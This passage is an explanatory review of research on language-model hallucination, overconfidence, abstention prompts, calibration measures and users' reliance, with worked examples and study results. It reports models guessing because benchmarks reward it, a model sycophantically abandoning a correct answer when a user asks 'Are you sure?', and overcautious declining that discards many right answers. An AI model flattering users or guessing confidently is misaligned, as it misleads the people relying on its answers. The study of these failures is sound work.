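# Prompting against hallucination and overconfidence in language models, and what practice does to users' reliance

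## What hallucination, overconfidence and reliance mean, and how each is measured

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, and the result is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A model can describe a court case that never took place as confidently as it states the boiling point of water. Researchers call the false statement a hallucination and the misplaced certainty overconfidence. Users are often advised to address both through their prompts, by telling the model to say when it is unsure, check its work and give its sources. Whether this works depends partly on the models and partly on the people who use them, and researchers measure the two in quite different ways.

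### Prompts and the people who write them

A prompt is the text that a model receives and responds to. It usually includes more than the question the user types into the chat window. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on how system prompts can bias a model, the system prompt tells the model to "provide healthy recipes", and the user then asks, "What should I cook?" The system prompt applies throughout the conversation and takes precedence over the user's prompt, which applies only to the current request.

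An app's developer normally writes its system prompt. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith call these developers "operators". They want the model to assume that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions. "Operator" and "user" are roles, so a programmer who builds an app and is its only customer fills both. Users can also write some standing instructions of their own, for instance in OpenAI's customizable chatbots. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) ranks these lowest, below rules from the model's maker and the deploying company that users can neither inspect nor change.

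A mitigation prompt is an instruction added to a request to reduce false or overconfident answers, such as "if you are not sure, say so". It can go in the system prompt or in the question. A researcher who uses the model through a programming interface often controls both. A person using a company's app controls only part of what the model receives, and the hidden part may already contain a similar or conflicting instruction.

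### False about the world, or unsupported by the text

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), follows earlier work in distinguishing factuality from faithfulness. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts, as when a model gives the capital of Saudi Arabia as Jeddah instead of Riyadh. A faithfulness error departs from the material the user has supplied. In one of the survey's examples, the user provides a sentence about plastic pollution harming marine life and asks what the harms are. The model answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, which may well be true but is not supported by the sentence.

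A summary that repeats a mistake in the original is faithful but false, while one that adds a correct date from the model's training data is true but unfaithful. Someone who tells a model to use only the attached document is asking for faithfulness, and the answer can be only as accurate as the document. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define both failures as an inaccurate picture of a reference "world", which may be a body of facts or a single text. Their definition is useful because it requires anyone who reports a hallucination rate to state which reference they checked the answers against.

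In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a narrower sense of "hallucination" that covers only confident errors. By their definition, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" is not a hallucination even if the year is wrong, because the reader has been warned. They reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Hallucination rates from two papers can therefore measure different things.

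Kim and colleagues also sort confident errors by asking the question again in other words, or with other instructions or settings, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the knowledge was accessible, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every version gets another confident error, they call it a "confabulation". The label depends on how many versions the researcher tried, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Still, the distinction suggests that rewording a prompt cannot supply knowledge the model lacks and can at most get it to express doubt.

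### Answers given and answers withheld

Abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Models often guess instead, partly because most tests score both an abstention and a wrong answer as zero. Measuring a model that can abstain requires two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the false-answer rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

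Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 80 and declines 20, and 20 of its 80 answers are wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its false-answer rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Adding the mitigation prompt "answer only if you are sure" makes the model drop the 30 answers with the lowest confidence, of which 15 were wrong and 15 right. That leaves 50 answers with 5 errors, so the false-answer rate falls from 25% to 10% and coverage falls from 80% to 50%. The false-answer rate fell only because the model declined more questions. The model has learned nothing and is no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. A model that correctly answers one easy question and declines the other 99 has a false-answer rate of zero.

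For this reason, every result needs both numbers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also measure how many correct answers are lost to caution, by making the model give its best guess after each refusal. They can then calculate, out of all the questions the model would have answered correctly, the share it actually answered. If the invented model could not have correctly answered any of the 20 questions it declined from the start, the stricter prompt cut that share from 60 out of 60 to 45 out of 60.

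Many papers divide wrong answers by all the questions asked, not by the answers given, which can also mislead. By that measure, the invented model's error rate fell from 20% to 5%. But the rate would fall even if the model declined questions at random. If 30 of the original 80 answers were discarded at random, the expected number of errors per 100 questions would drop from 20 to 12.5, although the remaining answers would be wrong just as often, on average, as before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Per question asked, the first model's error rate is 0.05% and the second's is 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its surest 5% of answers. They therefore compare error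 rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. Where a study has not done that, a lower false-answer rate shows that the model's behavior changed, but not whether it got better at choosing which questions to answer.

Some prompts include a stated threshold, which is the minimum probability of being right at which the model should answer, as in "answer only if you are at least 75% likely to be right". Raising the threshold should produce fewer but more accurate answers, provided that the model's confidence is related to its accuracy.

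### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the standard definition, given in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a well-calibrated model is correct on a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A model is overconfident when its confidence, stated or implied, is higher than its accuracy.

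The usual measure is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%, a gap of 10 points. It gives the other 40 at 50% confidence and gets 22 right, which is 55%, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points. This doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy and is positive for overconfidence.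 Here that is 74 − 70, or +4 points. It is smaller than 8 because the underconfident answers partly cancel the overconfident ones.

Both figures are easy to game. If the same model attached "70%" to every answer, its calibration error would drop to zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to look up. The Brier score partly guards against this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The original model scores 0.202 and the one that always reports 70% scores 0.210, so the informative model does only slightly better.

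The source of the confidence also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three: the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text, its behavior (hedging or declining), and verbalized confidence (the model's own statement, in words or as a number, of how sure it is). These can give conflicting results. Chatbot users normally see only the text, so they judge confidence by the words, which a prompt can easily change. If a prompt merely makes the model hedge on everything, the answers sound humbler, but readers still can't tell which ones to doubt.

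### What the reader does with the answer

The measures so far describe the model's output. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) introduces a tool for rating how reliable a model seems to its users. It argues that the usual classifications of hallucination consider only the text. Under these classifications, a hedged falsehood that the reader notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on.

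Reliance is what the reader does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behavior and keep it apart from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust can lead someone to accept an answer, but so can a deadline. A survey of how far people trust chatbots therefore does not measure how often they accept a chatbot's mistakes. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review from Microsoft, set out the four possible cases in a grid:

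| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts, and the simplest measure of underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects. The two should be reported together, for much the same reason as coverage and the false-answer rate. For example, a user might see 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accept 90% of them regardless of whether they are right. She would accept 18 wrong answers (90% overreliance) and reject 8 right ones (10% underreliance). If a warning that chatbots make things up led her to accept only 60%, still regardless of whether they are right, she would accept 12 wrong answers (60% overreliance) and reject 32 right ones (40%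 underreliance).

Her bad decisions rose from 26 to 44 after the warning, but a study that measured only overreliance would count the warning as a success. She accepted 6 fewer false answers and rejected 24 more true ones, which is a good trade only if accepting a false answer does her more than four times as much harm as rejecting a true one, as it might with drug doses. If she had become a better judge, the gap between how often she accepts true answers and how often she accepts false ones would have widened, but it was zero both before and after the warning.

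Passi and colleagues point out a weakness in the grid, which assumes that each answer is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. A page of chatbot prose may be correct except for one figure. They describe an alternative from Fok and Weld, who would judge the user's decision by what the user could reasonably expect beforehand. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has behaved sensibly, even when the system fails. Most studies judge by the outcome instead, and would count deferring to the system in that case as overreliance.

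Checking is any step a user takes to test an answer, such as opening a source, working the problem out alone or questioning the model. It is separate from accepting or rejecting the answer. The suspicious user above rejected 40 answers without checking any. Another user might look up every claim, find it correct and accept it, and a table of acceptances would not distinguish her from someone who accepted every claim without checking.

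Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user says or seems to believe, even when it is wrong. This makes questioning the model a weaker check than it seems. Passi and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says where the Taj Mahal is, but apologizes and says it is in Australia when the user asks "Are you sure?" A model may change its answer only because the user challenged it. It may also repeat a belief that the user revealed in the question, which looks like confirmation and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, discourages critical evaluation.

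### From a good prompt to a careful user

The case for teaching people to prompt better depends on three links, each of which needs its own evidence. The link from prompt to output holds if adding a certain instruction lowers the model's false-answer rate without reducing coverage too much, or brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. Researchers can test this without users by running the same questions with and without the instruction.

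The link from user to prompt is the claim that people can produce that change themselves. A laboratory success does not show that they can, because the researcher has usually chosen the wording with care and applies it to every question. A user has to suspect that the model might be wrong, remember the instruction, and phrase the question without giving away a preferred answer, all while working with a system prompt she cannot see. Skill may also not matter, if clumsy wording works as well as careful wording. Only a study in which different people write the prompts, and someone scores the resulting answers, can settle this.

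Practice in prompting could make people check answers more or less often. Someone who has watched a model invent a reference may start opening references, while someone who has learned a phrase that supposedly prevents hallucinations may feel no need to check. Being good at prompting does not guarantee that a person will check the answer afterwards. AI literacy training teaches how models work, where they fail and how to use them, and may or may not include practice in prompting, so an increase in checking after a course does not by itself show that the prompting practice was responsible.

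A prompt can reduce the model's errors without reducing the number the user accepts, as the invented numbers from earlier illustrate. With the plain prompt, the model gives 80 answers, 20 of them wrong. If the user checks them and catches three-quarters of the errors, she accepts 5 wrong answers. With the cautious prompt, the model gives 50 answers, 5 of them wrong. If she stops checking because she trusts this prompt, she again accepts 5 wrong answers. She does less work than with the plain prompt, but gets 15 fewer right answers.

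## What a prompt can change in a model: theory and studies of its internals

A prompt reaches a model after its training is over, so what it can change depends on why the model makes things up. The most developed explanation comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom have worked at OpenAI. They published it as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and then in revised form in Nature, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that training on text leaves a model unable to tell some true statements from false ones, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

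### Where the errors come from

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The collection contains falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce errors even if every text in it were true.

Their proof relates generating text to binary classification, the task of sorting items into two groups. Computer scientists understand fairly well when binary classification goes wrong. Here the items are plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half false ones picked at random, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. A language model can be used for this because it has some probability of producing any given statement. If that probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, the statement is labeled valid. Otherwise it is labeled invalid.

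Mistakes in the sorting then show up as mistakes in the writing. If a false statement passes, the model's probability of producing it is above the cutoff, so the model will sometimes write it. The case where true statements fail is less obvious. Pretraining pushes a model to give the statements below the cutoff about as much probability, in total, as they have in the training data. True statements down there can hold only a little of it, since each is below the cutoff and there are few of them, so most of the rest goes to false ones. The result is approximately:

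error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The factor of two comes from true and false statements each making up half of the pile. The exact version also subtracts the ratio of true statements to false ones and a measure of miscalibration from the right-hand side. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and the miscalibration is small when pretraining has gone normally.

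For example, suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid, including the true one. Its sorting error is 50%, because it gets the false half of the pile right and the true half wrong. Twice that, minus 1/364, is about 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random has about the same error rate, since it is wrong 364 times in 365.

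Spelling is different because it has patterns, and a model that has learned them can reject a misspelling it has never seen. In between are errors where a pattern exists but the model's design makes it hard to learn. For example, models read text in chunks called tokens, not as individual letters, which makes letters hard to count. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time.

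### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are like the unknown birthday. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen exactly once. Turing's method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that her next bird will be a species new to her. If she had seen every species on her list a dozen times, the list would probably be close to complete, but many species seen only once suggest that she has missed many more.

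The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well get those single-appearance birthdays right, but their number indicates how many others never appeared in the data. Country capitals appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

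They also note that the one-off rule doesn't explain invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few titles should be one-offs. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. The rule gives a minimum error rate, and only for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them.

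None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that models can abstain when they are uncertain. The theory describes a model straight out of pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to stop it from inventing things, and the theory doesn't explain why it still does so after that training.

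### Why the guessing survives

Most benchmarks score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. For a model that is 5% sure of its best guess on a 1-point question, the expected score is 0.05 from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Under WildBench's instructions, a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6 out of 10 and one that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could score below a hallucination.

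Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so the scores plausibly shape the models. This half of the account is less well supported than the mathematics because it rests on a survey of benchmarks and an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under each scoring rule to see which guessed more.

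### The rule for a stated threshold

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty. Suppose the aim is for a model to answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's probability of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is:

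*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) starts from the penalty, λ, and derives the same rule, with a threshold of λ/(1 + λ).

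The rule depends on the model's *p* being accurate. A model that assigns its answers an 80% chance of being right, but is right only 60% of the time, will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Stating a threshold sets how high *p* must be for the model to answer, but does not correct the model's estimate of *p*.

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if its text makes clear how errors and abstentions will be scored. One of their examples includes the rule that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain when it is less than 50% confident. In their experiments they used an equivalent version that is easier to understand, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and abstaining earns partial credit. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

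They want developers to rewrite existing benchmarks this way instead of adding separate hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards. If the penalty is hidden, the prompt doesn't specify how cautious the model should be, and the right amount of caution differs between a pub quiz and the load limit of an elevator. Putting the rubric in the question also lets a grader run the same questions at several penalties and check whether the model adjusts. In their test of four frontier models, the models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

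### What an instruction can add

An open rubric is a kind of mitigation prompt. The theory implies that no such prompt can make a model give a person's birthday correctly, except by luck, if the date never appeared in the training data. The prompt can make the model decline, hedge or guess.

A test of GPT-5-mini shows this in reverse. Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA questions with an instruction that errors carried no penalty, so the model should always give its best guess. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model had evidently been declining questions it was more likely to get wrong, since only about 9% of its extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of its original ones. The instruction supplied no new facts, but it did bring out a few that the model had been withholding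 out of caution.

Rewording a question can also bring out knowledge that the model already has, as with the "semantic illusions" studied by Kim and colleagues. A prompt can do more only if it adds text, such as an attached document or web search results, or leads the model to do more computation. For example, writing out D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K one letter at a time before counting makes the problem easier for the model, but the instruction "Be accurate" by itself supplies neither text nor a method.

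### Does the model have a signal to act on?

An instruction to decline when unsure can work well only if a signal inside the model tracks how likely it is to be right and affects whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, into multiple-choice questions with four options.

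The researchers first had each model choose an option, with no way to decline. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, so they used the probability it gave to its chosen option as a measure of its confidence. The raw probabilities were too high, so they rescaled them using a separate set of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

The researchers then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. Its confidence from the earlier round was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty or their topic and phrasing. An increase of 10 points in confidence made declining about 12 points less likely.

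Still, the caution removed more right answers than wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 363 to 134 and its right answers from 637 to 300. By the scoring rule above, losing 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about 1.5 times the credit for a right one. Although the model declined more than half of the questions, the share of its answers that were wrong fell only from 36% to 31%. Of the predictors the researchers tried, confidence best predicted whether the model would decline, but much of the declining had little to do with whether it would have been right.

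A correlation between confidence and declining to answer could have some other cause, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the model. They used Gemma because researchers can inspect its internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text). They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and averaged the activations in each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction that they could add to or subtract from the activations while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

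Without the intervention, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of these questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% under the low-confidence push to 53.7% under the high-confidence one. The intervention changed how often Gemma answered but barely improved its choice of which questions to answer.

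However, the design has a weakness: the researchers picked the high- and low-confidence examples using the gap between Gemma's probability for its best option and its probability for declining. The direction they extracted therefore includes some tendency to decline, so it is not surprising that adding or subtracting it changes how often Gemma declines. Their statistical breakdown attributes about two-thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but it measures confidence by the same gap. The experiment makes a good case that a signal in the activations controls declining, but it is harder to say whether that signal is an estimate of being right. When the researchers used Gemma's activations just before it answered to predict whether the answer would be correct, they scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

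### How closely models follow a stated threshold

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, to answer if that likelihood was above a threshold of *T*%, and otherwise to pick the option for seeking advice. The researchers varied *T* from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only 46%, although a model that followed the instruction literally would always have answered. The formula that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its behavior implies that even at a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 60%. A threshold of 10% should never have led it to decline, because its confidence, measured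 as the probability of the most likely of four options, was always at least 25%.

Raising the threshold *T* by 10 points also increased the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o did give by only about 1 point. A user who writes "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" therefore gets a more cautious model, but can't assume that 90% of its answers will be right.

DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 76%. But it shifted from answering to declining very gradually as the threshold rose. By the fitted curve, at 80% confidence and a threshold of 50%, it would still decline about a third of the time.

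Gemma barely responded to the prompt that worked on the other three, and declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases with the same meaning. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase that worked best for the main experiment, so Gemma's results reflect a favorable wording rather than what a user's first attempt would achieve. Gemma's response to the paraphrases is probably the paper's most useful result on whether wording matters, even though it came from fixing a problem with the method.

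The models' stated confidence, collected separately, also helped predict whether they would decline to answer, even though it was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's stated confidence is only loosely related to how likely it is to be right, for reasons better discussed with the experiments on stated confidence.

### From the laboratory to an ordinary request

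Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that very few people write a confidence threshold into a request. People write something like "if you're not sure, say so", which leaves the model to apply a threshold the user doesn't see. When Kumaran and colleagues gave their models the same general warning to be careful, the threshold differed between models. Gemma was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 38%, compared with about 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o.

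Sometimes such an instruction has no visible effect. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. One question put to one model is little evidence of how often the phrase fails. But the theory could not have predicted whether the instruction would work, because it gives only a minimum error rate for a pretrained model and the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chances of being right. Neither is enough to predict how a given chatbot will respond to a particular phrase after further training and under a system prompt the user can't see.

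The experiment on internals is closer to real prompting, but most of the models could answer only with a single digit, with no room to reason, and every question had an answer among the options. A typical chatbot reply is much longer. Suppose a page contains 20 separate claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole page is correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model told to answer only if 75% sure would write the page if it applied the rule to each claim, but decline if it applied the rule to the page as a whole.

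## Experiments that let the model decline or tell it when to answer

The simplest prompt against hallucination tells a model it may say "I don't know". Zong and colleagues tried this on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. When told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29% and got 22% of those wrong.

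### The price of permission

The trade is easier to judge in counts:

| Per 1,000 questions | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 453 | 226 |
| Wrong answers | 517 | 64 |
| Declined | 30 | 710 |

The instruction removed 453 wrong answers and 227 right ones. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, this raises the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than half the credit for a right one. The instruction is therefore a poor choice when wrong answers do little harm, such as when someone wants a lead to look up.

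The researchers then made the model guess at the 710 questions it had declined, and it got about 257 right. It could therefore have answered about 483 questions correctly, but had answered only 226 of them (47%) when allowed to decline. It still chose fairly well which questions to decline, because 22% of its remaining answers were wrong, compared with about half if it had declined 710 questions at random.

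The same instruction affected other models very differently. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from answering nearly every question to answering 70% of them, and its false-answer rate fell from 44% to 32.5%. Meta's Llama-3-8B, an older and much smaller model, answered only 2 questions in 1,000. A phrase that helps with one chatbot could therefore make another useless.

### Adding confidence, points and principles

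A prompt that only permits the model to decline doesn't specify how confident it should be before it answers. Zong and colleagues designed a longer prompt with more guidance, called I-CALM. It instructs the model to state its confidence in its answer and sets out a scoring scheme: 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and minus 1 for a wrong answer. It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

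Under these payoffs, a model that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average by answering. That is more than the 0.4 points for declining only when *p* is above 0.7.

To measure how well a model chooses when to decline, the researchers use the forced guesses to sort all its answers, given or withheld, into right and wrong. They then subtract the share of right answers it withheld from the share of wrong answers it withheld. A model that declines at random scores 0, and one that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1. With plain permission to decline, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, for a score of about 0.35.

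This score has a weakness: it is also close to zero for any model that declines almost nothing or almost everything, however well it chooses. A prompt can therefore raise the score just by moving coverage toward the middle. A fair comparison keeps coverage fixed, and the researchers made one. They ranked the answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the highest-ranked ones until coverage matched that of I-CALM:

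| Model | Coverage | False-answer rate, ranking by stated confidence | False-answer rate, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

Simple ranking did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, slightly worse for Gemini and clearly worse for Llama. The researchers report that I-CALM improved the selection score by 28.7% on average. The score fell 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

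None of the three models kept to the implied threshold of 70%. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above that would get more than 70% of its answers right. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini got 64.5% of its answers right, Gemini 67.8% and Llama 48.5%.

The researchers also removed one part of the prompt at a time and retested GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and the false-answer rate from 36% to 43%. Without the principles, coverage rose to 68% and the false-answer rate to 42%, although the principles mention neither points nor probabilities. Without the request for confidence, coverage fell to 25% and the false-answer rate to 26%, so having to state a number apparently made the model more willing to answer.

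Across all the prompt versions tested on GPT-5 mini, the results lay close to a single curve, with fewer false answers when the model declined more often. The parts of the prompt therefore seem to have mainly affected how often this model declined, and much less how well it chose which questions to decline.

Another test changed the size of the payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate stayed about the same, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 points to 40 cut the rate to 28.5%. A right answer still earned only 1 point, so the model should have declined every time, but it gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of.

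### Penalties of up to 100 points

Researchers at the University of Southern California had already seen this indifference to penalties in January 2026. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, they gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, a test called RiskEval. The questions came from grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for replying "ABSTAIN", and the penalty for a wrong answer varied up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

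The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, although even a 10-point penalty requires 91% confidence to justify answering. Its choices to answer or decline matched the best choice under the scoring rule, given its stated confidence, only 26% of the time.

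The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. They divided each score by 1 plus the penalty so that they could average across penalties of different sizes. On the hardest exam, discarding the low-confidence answers raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and the smaller GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to −0.004. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained information that they had not used in deciding whether to answer. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

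A more explicit prompt also barely changed the models' behavior. It told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough. The samples were fairly small, with 128 questions from the hardest exam at each penalty, but the result was similar across ten models from several companies.

### Four frontier models told the penalty

In a February 2026 case study, Kalai and colleagues got a stronger response from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, and the matching credit for declining, to each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

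With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a model's score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. The researchers compared prompts that stated this rule with prompts that didn't. They also tried a procedure in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Two answers compared, rule not stated | Two answers compared, rule stated |
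|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and it helped Grok 4 the most. For Gemini and GPT-5, comparing two answers without mentioning any rule worked better than stating the rule, and for the other two models it worked about as well. Comparing answers takes more computation, because the model has to answer twice and then evaluate the result.

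At the higher thresholds, where a wrong answer loses 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero when they answered each question once. They had become more cautious, but declining every question would have scored higher. Caution also means fewer correct answers when mistakes carry no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly when told never to decline, compared with 37% when the prompt gave no rule. The other three models gained at most one percentage point.

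### One line against the whole range of thresholds

A model that declines more often when given a threshold may be following the number or only reacting to the mention of declining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested these two explanations separately. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was asked 500 questions, half from the PopQA dataset and half from TriviaQA.

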